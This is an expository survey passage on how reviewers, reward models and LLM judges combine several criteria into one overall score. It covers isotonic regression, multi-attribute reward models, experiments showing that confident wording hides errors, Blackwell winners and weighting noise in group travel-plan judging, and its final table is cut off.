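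The two kinds of question should give compatible answers. Suppose a model estimates that someone would pay up to $400 for one flight and $330 for another, and the listed prices are $350 and $250. The first flight offers a surplus of $50 and the second $80. If asked to compare the flights directly, the model should answer that the second could cost $30 more than its listed price before the two were equally good value.

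Ford and colleagues put 300 such questions to each model 15 times and averaged the answers, so that random variation wouldn't count as inconsistency. They divided the questions into nine groups and, for each group, looked for one set of dollar values that could reproduce all the averages. They rejected this possibility in all nine groups for five models, and in four groups for the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B. The best-fitting values had a typical error of 1.6% to 6.1% of the listed prices for flights and apartments, but 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels.

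Ford and colleagues compared the two kinds of question pair by pair and found a statistically significant disagreement in 42% to 88% of pairs, depending on the model. Most of these disagreements were only in the size of the preference, but in 2% to 13% of pairs the two methods showed clear preferences for opposite offers. A system that chose a hotel for someone could therefore pick a different one depending on how its designer had phrased the question.

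The audit assumes that an offer's value is the item's value minus its price, which may not hold for someone on a tight budget. It also includes no human respondents, and people contradict themselves too, so it can't show whether models are less consistent than the stakeholders they would replace, or which of the two questions gets closer to what a real person wants. Ford and colleagues advise designers to repeat the audit on their own items and, where possible, to check a model's judgements against people's.

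Direct comparisons with people give mixed results. *Simulating and Analysing Human Survey Responses with Large Language Models* (2025) tested how well models could predict choices in a survey about energy. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, was right 77% of the time, and the respondent's previous choices were the most useful information to give a model. The paper concluded that the models did better than chance but not well enough for practical use. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may predict better. *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026), which builds simulated customers from people's product reviews, also cautions that conjoint designs made for humans need adjusting before models can answer them.

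Adding simulated respondents reduces random error but not an error they share. Suppose 100 people and 900 copies of a model answered the water-quality survey, and the model's mean valuation of the policy was four times the human mean. Averaging all 1,000 answers would give 3.7 times the human value, with a misleadingly small margin of error. The 100 people would be more useful as a separate sample for measuring the model's error. Even then, a correction estimated from mostly healthy respondents might not hold for patients with kidney disease, whose answers about painkillers a hospital most needs.

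## Records of reviewers who rate both the parts and the whole

Conjoint surveys ask people about invented answers. Many reviewers supply similar evidence about real things, because they score several criteria and then give an overall score. Hotel guests rate the cleanliness and the location as well as the stay, and conference referees rate a paper's soundness as well as the paper. From enough such reviews, an analyst can estimate how criterion scores turn into an overall score. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, call this mapping the evaluators' "preference function" and write

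overall score = f(criterion scores) + noise.

This f is the value function from the first section, except that it usually describes a crowd instead of one stakeholder. Differences between reviewers then become part of the noise.

### Fitting a weighted sum

The usual method is linear regression. The analyst assumes that the overall score is a constant plus a weighted sum of the criterion scores, and chooses the constant and weights that minimise the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. Kitch and Shah compare their method with a version of this regression that doesn't allow negative weights, so that a better criterion score never lowers the prediction.

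People often use non-linear rules. Kitch and Shah cite interviews about who should receive a donated kidney, in which 10 of 20 participants used thresholds or other such rules. They also cite a survey of 83 papers that relied on linear regression, only 15 of which directly checked whether the relationship was linear.

Suppose a reviewer scores correctness and grounding each from 1 to 3. She rates the whole answer 8 out of 10 if both scores are at least 2, and 2 out of 10 otherwise.

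| Correctness | Grounding | Her rating | Best linear fit | Isotonic fit | Compromise (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 4.4 | 2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 4.4 | 2 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 4.4 | 8 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 7.4 | 8 | 7.7 |

The best linear fit gives 4.4 to the answer she accepts, which has two middling scores, and also to both of the lopsided answers she rejects. No other weights would separate them properly, because the accepted answer lies exactly halfway between the two lopsided ones, so at least one of those always scores at least as high. Answer C in the painkiller example lost every weighted sum for much the same reason.

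### How badly sums can fail

A generalised additive model is more flexible because it can transform each criterion score before adding, and transform the total afterwards. It can fit the threshold rule above, but not every sensible rule. Suppose a reviewer prefers an answer that scores (1, 2) on correctness and grounding to one that scores (2, 1). In an additive model, raising grounding from 1 to 2 must then add more than raising correctness from 1 to 2. Suppose she also prefers (2, 3) to (3, 2). Then raising grounding from 2 to 3 must also add more than raising correctness from 2 to 3. Together, these steps imply that she prefers (1, 3) to (3, 1). If she actually prefers (3, 1), no additive model fits her, even if she always likes higher scores.

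Kitch and Shah use contradictions of this kind to prove that a very broad class of models, including additive models with products of criteria, cannot accurately learn some preference functions. With at least two criteria and four possible scores on each, the error stays above a fixed level even with unlimited data. They say this is as bad as random guessing, up to a constant factor.

The small constant makes this result much less alarming. On an overall scale from 0 to 1, the proof guarantees a mean squared error of at least 1/18,432, which corresponds to a typical error of less than 1% of the scale. Guesses spread evenly over the scale have a mean squared error of at least 1/12, more than 1,500 times as large. The true worst case may be far worse than the proven bound, but the theorem doesn't show this. A companion theorem shows that additive models without products can also misorder or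 tie a fixed share of all pairs.

Regression weights can mislead even about which criterion matters more. Suppose a reviewer approves an answer only if it is both correct and grounded, so the two qualities matter equally. She sees 150 answers: 50 with both qualities, 40 that are only correct, 10 that are only grounded, and 50 with neither. If approval counts as 1 and rejection as 0, ordinary regression gives correctness a weight of 0.27 and grounding a weight of 0.73. Grounding looks more important because she approves 50 of the 60 grounded answers but only 50 of the 90 correct ones. Kitch and Shah prove that an uneven sample can reverse the order of importance even when the ratings contain no noise.

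### Isotonic regression and a pull towards the line

Isotonic regression assumes no particular formula, only that a better criterion score never lowers the overall score. It estimates a separate overall score for each combination of criterion scores, keeping these estimates as close to the reviewers' overall ratings as that assumption allows.

Suppose correctness is the only criterion, and answers scoring 1, 2, 3 and 4 have average overall ratings of 2.0, 3.4, 3.0 and 4.2, each from the same number of reviews. The fall from 3.4 to 3.0 breaks the rule, so the method replaces both numbers with their average, 3.2, and keeps the others. With several criteria, the rule applies only when one combination of scores is at least as high as another on every criterion. The fitted function is therefore consistent with Pareto dominance but can otherwise take any shape, including a threshold or the minimum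 of the scores.

This flexibility requires a lot of data. Three criteria scored from 1 to 4 have 64 combinations, but six criteria scored from 1 to 5 have 15,625. Many combinations will have few reviews, and a fully flexible fit will follow the noise in them. Kitch and Shah therefore choose f to minimise

average of (f(x) − rating)² over reviews + λ × average of (f(x) − g(x))² over combinations.

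Here x is a combination of criterion scores, and g is a linear function fitted together with f. When λ is 0, this is isotonic regression. As λ grows, the penalty pulls f towards a weighted sum, and an infinite λ gives linear regression. In the table above, setting λ to 1 puts each value halfway between the reviewer's rating and the linear fit. For combinations that no reviewer used, the method takes the midpoint of the values that would keep f non-decreasing.

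Kitch and Shah choose λ by cross-validation. They fit the model to three quarters of the reviews with each of 20 values of λ, including 0 and infinity, and measure how well each version predicts the remaining quarter. They then keep the value that predicts best and fit the model again to all the reviews.

They prove that if the true function is linear, this is less accurate than linear regression by at most a modest factor. If the function is merely non-decreasing, the error still shrinks to zero as reviews accumulate, provided that every combination has some chance of appearing. But their bound on the error shrinks slowly, roughly as N^(−1/d) for N reviews and d criteria. Halving the bound takes about 8 times as many reviews with three criteria, and 32 times as many with five.

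In simulations with two criteria, the method did about as well as linear regression when the true rule was linear. When the true rule took the lower of two weighted scores, linear regression's average error was 1.2 times the method's with 50 reviews and over 13 times the method's with 1,000.

### What hotel guests' ratings show

Real ratings are noisier. Kitch and Shah used Tripadvisor reviews in which guests gave 1 to 5 stars to the whole stay and to its value, rooms, location, cleanliness, service and sleep quality. They fitted both methods to 80% of the reviews and tested them on the rest.

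For 332,349 reviews from 2019, linear regression had a mean squared prediction error of 0.245, and the new method reduced it to 0.217. Most of that error is unavoidable, because guests who give identical scores on all six criteria still give different overall ratings. To estimate the unavoidable part, Kitch and Shah found the non-decreasing function that fitted the test reviews best with hindsight. They called its error irreducible and anything above it reducible. The new method cut the reducible error by 69%, from 0.041 to 0.013, and by 54% to 61% for business travellers, couples and families.

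Both figures describe the same improvement. The typical prediction error fell only from 0.49 to 0.47 stars, since about five sixths of linear regression's squared error was irreducible. Kitch and Shah acknowledge that the gain is small relative to the noise, and suggest that linear regression may be enough for predicting overall scores alone. Their method is more useful for learning what guests value. With the other criteria at 3 stars, raising service, location or value from 4 to 5 stars made almost no difference, but raising service from 1 to 2 stars made a large one, which a single weight for service would not show.

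### Human and machine referees

Kitch and Shah also compared the preference functions of people and language models. They used reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, with about 27,800 reviews each from human referees, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Reviewers scored each paper's soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4, and the whole paper from 1 to 10.

| Reviewer | Irreducible error | Mean squared difference from the human function |
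|---|---|---|
| Human referees | 1.251 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.321 | 0.971 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.139 | 5.157 |

GPT-4o turned criterion scores into verdicts much more consistently than the human referees did. This is unsurprising, since its reviews all came from one model and the human reviews came from many people. Llama, however, was almost as inconsistent as the human referees as a group. Given the same criterion scores, GPT-4o's fitted verdict typically differed from the human one by about 1 point, and Llama's by about 2.3.

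The comparison covers only how the reviewers combine their scores. A model could match the human function perfectly and still give a bad paper 4 for soundness. GPT-4o also used a narrower range of criterion scores, so part of the comparison probably rests on combinations that it rarely or never gave. Kitch and Shah present the comparison as a case study, and both models are now old.

### How much do referees' different weights matter?

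The philosopher Carole Lee uses the term "commensuration bias" for inconsistency in how reviewers convert distinct qualities into a single score. Two reviewers may agree that a paper is sound, badly written and not very original, yet disagree about whether to accept it. Kitch and Shah measure this bias in each review as the gap between the reviewer's overall score and the one the community's preference function gives for the same criterion scores.

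In 75,859 reviews from ICLR 2026, contribution accounted for 47% of the criteria's power to predict the overall score, more than soundness or presentation. The criteria also reinforced one another. An extra point on one criterion added about 0.4 to the overall score when the others were at 1 or 2, but about 1.2 when they were at 3 or 4. Cross-validation selected a λ of 0, and the purely linear model predicted worst of all the versions.

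The median gap was about 0.8 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and 1% of reviews had a gap of more than 3. To estimate the consequences, Kitch and Shah used a simplified model in which the conference accepts the 29% of papers with the highest average overall scores. They then replaced every referee's overall score with the community's score for the same criteria, which changed nearly 16% of decisions.

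Differences in weights explain only part of the 16%. Referees could choose only even numbers, so one who thought a paper deserved a 5 had to give it a 4 or 6, which creates a gap of 1 even if her weights are typical. Kitch and Shah also note that a referee may have a good reason that none of the three criteria captures, and that area chairs make the actual decisions. Many papers are also close to the cut-off. In the same model, moving one randomly chosen referee's score by one step would change the decision on about 30% of papers. The method therefore seems better suited to flagging reviews for a second look than to correcting them automatically.

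### When the verdict comes first

All of this assumes that referees base their verdicts on the criterion scores. A referee may instead dislike a paper, decide to reject it, and then mark down its soundness so that the form looks consistent. The estimated function would then describe how she justifies her verdicts.

The records can't distinguish these cases. If every referee decided on the verdict first and then copied it into the three criterion boxes with a little random variation, a regression would find three positive weights and predict the verdict well, even though no criterion had influenced it. Isotonic regression would have the same problem, because higher criterion scores would still go with higher verdicts. Having different people score the criteria and the whole would prevent referees from adjusting their criterion scores to match their own verdicts, but it would add the differences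 between the two groups to the noise.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of AI answers, shows how hard such ratings are to interpret. Annotators rated 21,362 responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Helpfulness correlated with correctness at 0.943, but with coherence at only 0.498 and with verbosity at 0.060. Annotators may have cared about little except correctness, or they may have formed one impression of each response and based both ratings on it.

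The dataset also leaves out some of the disagreement between annotators. The team dropped about 10% of samples because their helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, though it acknowledged that such differences can reflect individual preferences. All the annotators were based in the US. *HelpSteer* (2023), which describes an earlier dataset also rated only by US-based annotators, warns that its ratings probably reflect what Americans consider helpful.

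### Reward models that score attributes

Developers have used such ratings to build reward models that score several attributes and then combine the scores. Two examples from 2024, though no longer state of the art, show where the weights for combining them can come from.

NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 340B Reward on HelpSteer2. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), its final layer produces five numbers, one for each attribute. NVIDIA's researchers preferred this design to a model trained on pairwise choices because it was better at separating real helpfulness from irrelevant features such as length. They also trained a smaller version on Llama 3 70B, and merged its scores into a "goodness score":

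0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence.

Wang, Dong and colleagues chose these weights because they best separated the better responses from the worse ones on prompts from RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with known winners. Nobody asked users how much correctness they would give up for coherence. RewardBench also isn't an independent test of these weights, because they were chosen to fit it.

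The weights are hard to interpret as priorities. Helpfulness is already an overall judgement, so correctness counts once directly and again through helpfulness. Because the two ratings nearly always move together, shifting weight from one to the other would also change few rankings. The formula therefore doesn't show that correctness matters about 1.2 times (0.8/0.65) as much as helpfulness.

A large weight on correctness also doesn't guarantee correct answers. When Wang, Dong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model to maximise the goodness score, its score on a general test of helpfulness rose from 7.96 to 8.13 out of 10, but its score on TruthfulQA, which they used to measure correctness, fell from 60.3% to 56.3%. They suspect it fell because the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions like those in TruthfulQA. Another training method that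 used the same goodness score didn't cause this fall.

### Weights that depend on the question

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) argue in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* that fixed weights are too rigid, because safety should count heavily when someone asks about explosives but hardly at all for a maths problem. Their reward model, ArmoRM, scores each response on 19 objectives, including helpfulness, truthfulness, safety and code readability. The ratings come from eight datasets, some rated by human annotators and some by GPT-4. The team kept similar objectives separate when different judges had rated them under different instructions.

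A second, small network takes only the prompt as input and produces 19 nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Most of the 19 scores rise with verbosity, so the researchers first subtract enough of the verbosity score from each to remove that correlation on a reference dataset. The final score is the weighted sum of these adjusted scores. The researchers froze the part that produces the 19 scores and used a Bradley–Terry model to train the small network to predict people's and models' choices between pairs of responses.

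Any summary of ArmoRM's weights is therefore only an average. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes software for inspecting reward models, warns that treating ArmoRM as having one fixed direction of reward would be misleading.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench. A standard Bradley–Terry model of the same size scored 83.6, and Nemotron-4 340B Reward, which is over 40 times larger, scored 89.3. The comparison doesn't include a version of ArmoRM with fixed weights, so we can't tell from it how much the changing weights contributed.

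The weights depend on the question but not on the stakeholder, so a clinician and a patient who type the same question about painkillers get the same 19 weights. For any one question, the score is still a weighted sum, so it can fail to reproduce a threshold rule like the one in the table.

### Do reward models track separate qualities?

Newer studies test what a reward model has learned about each quality. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) froze a range of reward models and trained a simple classifier on each model's internal representation of a response to predict how people had labelled the response for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity or verbosity.

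No model ranked high on all six qualities. In the harder version, with three labels per quality, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B reached 87.3% on harmlessness but 51.5% on correctness, and RM-Mistral-7B reached 79.3% and 28.2%. A model can therefore be good at recognising harm but poor at recognising errors, although accuracies for different qualities aren't strictly comparable, because some labels are easier to guess. In the easier version, five models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, as they would if their classifiers always picked the more common label.

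A classifier's success also shows only that the model contains information about a quality, not that the reward depends on it. Huo and colleagues partly address this by training language models with ten different reward models. For each quality, the reward models that allowed better classification tended to produce better-performing language models, with correlations above 0.8.

Supplying some attributes explicitly may help reward models predict preferences. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) gave reward models four extra signals: a response's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and how closely it matched the prompt. The models' scores for picking the response people preferred rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Interactions between the signals mattered more than any signal alone, which is another reason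 to doubt a plain weighted sum.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 reward models on safety, moral norms, ethical reasoning and social bias, and studied five closely, including ArmoRM. Of these five, Skywork-8B was best on safety but fourth on ethical reasoning, while Eurus-RM-7B was best on moral norms and worst on safety. INF-ORM-70B had the highest RewardBench score but was not the best on safety, moral norms or ethical reasoning. Across 24 models, RewardBench scores correlated positively with avoiding racial stereotypes (0.56) but negatively with avoiding gender stereotypes (−0.37).

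Even a separate score for each quality depends on the wording of the prompt. When the prompt was a generic question, INF-ORM-70B picked the more pleasant of two situations 41.7% of the time, which is worse than chance. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez changed the prompt to ask for a pleasant situation, it was right 69.3% of the time.

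## Controlled experiments on overall judgements

Existing ratings can't show whether a reviewer's criterion scores led to her verdict or followed from it. An experiment can test this more directly by changing one thing and checking whether the verdict changes. One experiment varied how confidently a language model worded its answers. In another, people compared self-driving programs both overall and on separate criteria. A third measured how much an LLM judge's score changed when the wording of group travel plans changed but the plans did not.

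### Confident answers and missed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) begins with an ordinary rating study. Crowdworkers checked 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten types of error. A separate group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. In a regression of the overall ratings on the errors, refusing to answer had the largest effect. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the material in the prompt (failures of grounding) had much smaller effects.

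The raters may not have cared about factual errors, or they may not have noticed them. To test how well people could judge one quality at a time, Hosking and colleagues paired some answers with the wrong prompt, which made the answers irrelevant but no less true. The crowdworkers still marked more factual errors in these answers, even though their instructions defined a factual error as a false statement regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a first impression and let it influence every criterion. This supports the worry in the previous section that people can reach an overall verdict before they judge the individual qualities.

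In the main experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the style of 1,500 answers from five language models. They gave the models a hidden instruction to sound cautious and unsure, to sound authoritative and persuasive, to use simple words, or to use complex ones, or gave them no such instruction. One group of crowdworkers rated overall quality, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex each answer was. Because the instructions might also change how many errors the answers actually contained, the three researchers checked about 300 of the answers themselves.

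| Version | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex words | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowdworkers thought the authoritative answers were the most accurate of the first three versions and the cautious ones the least, while the researchers found the opposite. The rate of errors the researchers found was less than twice the crowdworkers' rate for the cautious answers, but 11 times as high for the authoritative ones. Complexity had no clear effect on how many factual errors the crowdworkers marked.

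The researchers' figures cover only about 60 answers per version, so the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be chance. The researchers also knew their own hypothesis and acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. The evidence that crowdworkers missed most errors in authoritative answers is stronger, because the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is so large. The researchers told crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But the crowdworkers earned £0.60 per pair of answers, and their median pay of over £13 an hour suggests that they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair.

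The effect on overall preference is less certain. Quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity, but good answers may come across as more assertive, and Hosking and colleagues leave the direction of cause open. The hidden instructions provide better evidence. The authoritative and complex versions received slightly higher quality ratings, and the cautious version received the lowest. However, the cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. The table leaves out refusals, but this does not correct for the difference in length.

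Hosking and colleagues also looked for signs that training on human preferences makes models more assertive. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same quality rating. They call this evidence preliminary because the two models also differ in other ways.

### Later tests of style

Later studies have tested parts of this result with different methods. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, isolated tone more carefully by swapping individual words such as "might" and "definitely". Each of 800 participants saw one image with a short scenario, along with an AI's moral judgement of it and the AI's reasoning. The researchers planted errors in some of the reasoning. Confident wording cut the odds that a participant reported an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording, but it had no significant effect on agreement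 with the judgement or trust in the system.

This supports the finding that people scrutinise confident text less, but not the finding that they rate it higher overall. The subject may explain the difference. People often have their own opinion on a moral question and can agree with the conclusion without relying on the reasoning, whereas few patients have their own opinion on whether ibuprofen is safe with lisinopril.

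Hedging can also help readers if it appears in the right places. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), participants read messages from a partner who had tried to place a puzzle piece, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that the piece was correct. With generic messages, the average rating was 77.6, and participants rated right and wrong placements almost equally. With hedged messages, the average fell to 56.1, but right placements scored 27.7 points higher than wrong ones. Hedging made the ratings more informative, although an evaluator who looked only at the average would conclude that it made the partner worse.

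A confidence indicator can affect how accurate people judge an answer to be about as much as its actual correctness does. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants rated the accuracy of chatbot answers that carried a high or low confidence indicator. Answers with a high indicator received an average rating of 3.77, and those with a low one 3.62. The averages for correct and incorrect answers were almost identical to these, at 3.77 and 3.62. Both effects are small compared with the typical variation in individual ratings, which was about 0.9.

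Other evidence suggests that some stylistic changes do little to win people over. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), changes in verbosity or sentiment moved human raters' average scores by less than 0.30 points. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers with more length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. On average, these features had a weak negative correlation with people's preferences (−0.12), but a positive one with a reward model's (0.36). Of the five, jargon is the closest to the complex language in the earlier experiment, so that experiment's correlation of 0.53 between complexity and quality probably doesn't mean that people like difficult words for their own sake.

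None of these studies repeats the original experiment with current models and factual answers. The best-supported conclusion is therefore only that confident wording makes readers less likely to report errors. How much it raises overall ratings probably depends on the task. The question matters in medicine, where *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that clinical answers with higher Bradley–Terry scores for overall preference tended to do worse on safety-critical criteria. The preferred answers were also longer, but nobody varied length or safety experimentally, so neither can be identified as the cause of the preference.

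### Comparing options on each criterion

If a single overall comparison mixes several considerations, one solution is to ask about each separately. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2021) develops a method for choosing a winner from such comparisons. It uses only the share of people who prefer one option to another on each criterion, so nobody has to give an answer a numerical score, such as 0.6 for harm avoidance.

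The data form a preference tensor, which is a stack of tables, one per criterion. Each entry P(i, i′; j) is the probability that a person prefers option i to option i′ on criterion j. Suppose 90% of patients find answer A about painkillers more complete than answer B, but only 30% think A is better at avoiding harm. A's score vector against B is then (0.9, 0.3), and B's against A is (0.1, 0.7). An option scores 0.5 against itself on every criterion.

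The hospital must also choose a target set, which contains all the score vectors it would accept. Suppose it wants at least 0.3 on completeness and 0.4 on harm avoidance, whichever answer it compares its choice with. The method also covers mixes, such as showing A to half the patients and B to the other half. It assumes that a mix's score on each criterion is the average of its parts' scores, weighted by how often each part appears.

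| Choice | Scores against A | Scores against B | Largest shortfall from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.1 |
| Always B | (0.1, 0.7) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.2 |
| Half A, half B | (0.3, 0.6) | (0.7, 0.4) | 0 |

The Blackwell winner is the mix whose worst-case distance from the target set is smallest:

Blackwell winner = the mix π that minimises max over π′ of distance(P(π, π′), S).

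Here π′ is any rival mix, P(π, π′) is the score vector of π against it, and S is the target set. The Blackwell winner is named after David Blackwell, a mathematician who studied games with vector-valued payoffs in 1956. In this example, only the half-and-half mix meets the target. If the hospital raised the completeness standard to 0.4, no mix would meet the target. The Blackwell winner would then show A two thirds of the time and fall short by 0.03 both on completeness against A and on harm avoidance against B.

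No weighted sum makes the half-and-half mix the sole winner. A scores highest if completeness has more than a third of the weight, B scores highest if it has less, and A, B and every mix of the two tie at exactly a third. Bhatia and colleagues prove that a target set can reproduce the result of any set of weights, but that for some target sets no weights can reproduce the Blackwell winner. With one criterion and a target of 0.5, the method gives the von Neumann winner, the kind of mix that Nash learning from human feedback is designed to find.

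The method needs many comparisons. For a fixed accuracy, the number needed grows in proportion to the number of criteria and to the square of the number of options, so doubling the models on a leaderboard requires about four times as many comparisons. Bhatia and colleagues show that, for many target sets, no method can use far fewer.

### The driving study

Bhatia and colleagues tested the method on simulated self-driving cars, so the results don't directly concern language models. They wrote five driving programs with different priorities. In the first phase, 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, watched animations of the programs. For every pair, they said which program was less aggressive, more predictable, quicker, more conservative and less likely to crash, and then which one they would choose for their own journey.

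A conservative program that avoided collisions won the overall comparisons. It also won under all nine sets of weights that the researchers tried, including the participants' own. The participants' weights were nearly equal, between 0.18 and 0.22 for each criterion, much like the importance ratings in PRISM.

The researchers chose two target sets before collecting any data. One put the highest minimum on avoiding crashes. The other set a minimum of 0.25 on every criterion and required the scores for avoiding aggression and crashes to add up to at least 0.9. Each target set produced a mix of the five programs, and a new group of 41 people compared both mixes with the original programs.

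In the study, 66% of participants preferred the mix from the second target set to the conservative program, but 71% preferred the conservative program to the mix from the first. Bhatia and colleagues report a one-sided p-value of 0.0298 for the second mix's win. Since either mix could have won, a simple correction for two tests would raise this to about 0.06. The study therefore offers some evidence that a good target set can lead to an option that overall comparisons and weighted sums miss. It also shows that a reasonable-looking target set can make things worse.

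The study's data also cast doubt on the assumption that a mix scores the average of its parts. If that were true, about 44% of participants should have judged each mix more conservative than the conservative program. Instead, 71% did so for the winning mix and 20% for the losing one. Chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large, although the two phases had different participants. All six questions also appeared on one page, so participants' overall impressions could have influenced their answers on each criterion.

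Mixing answers also differs from mixing driving programs. The simulated car chose a program at random every 18 time steps, so on longer routes each viewer could see a blend of cautious and bold driving. If a hospital shows answer A to half of its patients and answer B to the rest, each patient sees only one of them. The hospital could write a new answer that combines the two, but it would need to collect new comparisons to learn how people judge it.

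### One travel plan for several people

Scoring answers on separate criteria still doesn't settle whose preferences count. In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with LLM judges that scored a single travel plan for a whole group. One traveller might have limited mobility, another might want quiet places to take photographs, and a third might want to visit popular sights on a tight schedule.

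They started with five real requests and adapted each to groups of two, three, five and eight people. For each group they wrote a good, a medium and a poor plan, for a total of 60 plans. They reworded every plan 55 times, with five versions in each of 11 styles. Some versions changed only the formatting or headings. Others changed the order in which the plan discussed the travellers, or where it mentioned the people it served badly. The itinerary and the needs it met were supposed to stay the same. Three models, Qwen3.5-Plus, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored every version from 1 to 10.

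A fair judge would give all 55 versions of a plan the same score. In one plan for three people, changing only the order of the travellers moved Gemini's score from 3.5 to 5.5, and DeepSeek's scores ranged from 3.5 to 8.3. For good and medium plans, the variance across rewordings averaged 0.59 with two travellers and 1.10 with eight. When the judges scored identical text repeatedly, the variance with eight travellers was only 0.42. For poor plans, the variance across rewordings did not grow with the number of travellers, probably because their scores were already near the bottom of the scale.

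### Why weights matter only when people disagree

Zheng and colleagues argue that a judge giving one overall score does two jobs at once. It estimates how satisfied each traveller would be, and it decides how much each traveller counts. Their ideal score is a weighted sum of everyone's satisfaction, as in Harsanyi's theorem, with weights that add up to 1. The judge's actual score is

score = Σ (wᵢ + ηᵢ)(uᵢ + δᵢ) + ε,

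where wᵢ is the intended weight for person i and uᵢ is that person's true satisfaction. δᵢ is the judge's error about the person's satisfaction, ηᵢ is the drift in the person's weight, and ε is any remaining error. If the errors average zero and the different kinds are independent of one another, the variance of the score is

Σ wᵢ² Var(δᵢ) + Var(Σ ηᵢuᵢ) + Σ Var(ηᵢ)Var(δᵢ) + Var(ε).

The first term comes from misjudging satisfaction. The second comes from drifting weights, which Zheng and colleagues call weighting noise. The third comes from the two errors acting together, and the last is the remaining error.

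Because the weights always add up to 1, any weight one person gains comes from someone else. Drifting weights therefore affect the score only when people's satisfaction differs. If two travellers both have a satisfaction of 6, changing their weights from 50–50 to 60–40 leaves the score at 6. If the first has a satisfaction of 9 and the second 3, the same change raises the score from 6 to 6.6.

If everyone's weight drifts by a similar amount, the second term becomes

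n²/(n − 1) × (variance of each weight) × (variance of satisfaction across people),

where n is the number of people. With the travellers at 9 and 3 and weights that typically drift by 0.05, this is 4 × 0.0025 × 9 = 0.09, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.3 points. The first factor grows with the size of the group, but each person's weight is usually smaller in a larger group, so its drift may shrink too. The formula alone therefore doesn't imply that larger groups have noisier scores.

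### How much the weights drifted

To measure drift, Zheng and colleagues asked Gemini to report a satisfaction score and a weight for each traveller. They compared each weight with its average across rewordings of the same plan, and calculated how much the difference changed the final score. In one plan for five people, satisfaction scores ranged from 1 to 8. For one rewording, Gemini gave the two least satisfied people a combined weight of 60% instead of their average of 48%. Together with smaller changes to the other weights, this lowered the plan's score by about 0.7.

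With eight travellers, drift moved the score by 14.4% of the within-group standard deviation on average, and by 37.9% at the 95th percentile. With two travellers, the figures were 2.6% and 10.9%. Drift still explained only 5.3% of the total variance with eight travellers, because variance depends on squared distances. A source of error with a typical size of 23% of the standard deviation contributes about 5% of the variance, since 0.23² is about 0.05.

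Most of the instability therefore came from elsewhere, including the judge's changing estimates of how satisfied each person would be. Weighting noise matters mainly when two plans have similar scores. This happens often in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which trains a model by comparing the score of each of its answers to a prompt with the group's average, so a small shift in score can turn a reward into a penalty.

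Averaging many scores for the same plan would cancel out the random drift, but the result would still reflect the judge's average weights, which nobody chose. A rubric with separate qualities doesn't solve this either, because a judge that scores "fairness" or "meets everyone's needs" for a whole group still has to decide whose needs matter most.

### Fixing the weights in advance

The proposed remedy, DecompR, weights the travellers and estimates their satisfaction in separate steps. It first sets each traveller's weight from the request, before it processes any plan. Travellers with strict requirements, many preferences or conflicts with others get more weight, because a shared plan is more likely to sacrifice their needs. DecompR then evaluates each person's satisfaction separately, using tools and automatic checks for facts such as prices, and a language model for softer preferences.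 A fixed formula adds up the weighted results.

In Zheng and colleagues' invented example, three travellers have satisfactions of 0.40, 0.95 and 0.80. With equal weights, the plan scores 0.72. DecompR gives the first traveller, who has the most requirements, a weight of 0.67, which lowers the score to 0.55. Giving that traveller so much weight is an ethical choice, and stating the weight lets the developer see and debate it.

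The table shows how much Gemini's scores for good and medium plans varied across rewordings. The last three methods use the same satisfaction estimates, so they differ only in their weights.

| Scoring method | Variance with two travellers | Variance with eight travellers |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.45 | 1.57 |
| Checklist of yes-or-no questions | 1.10 | 2.22 |
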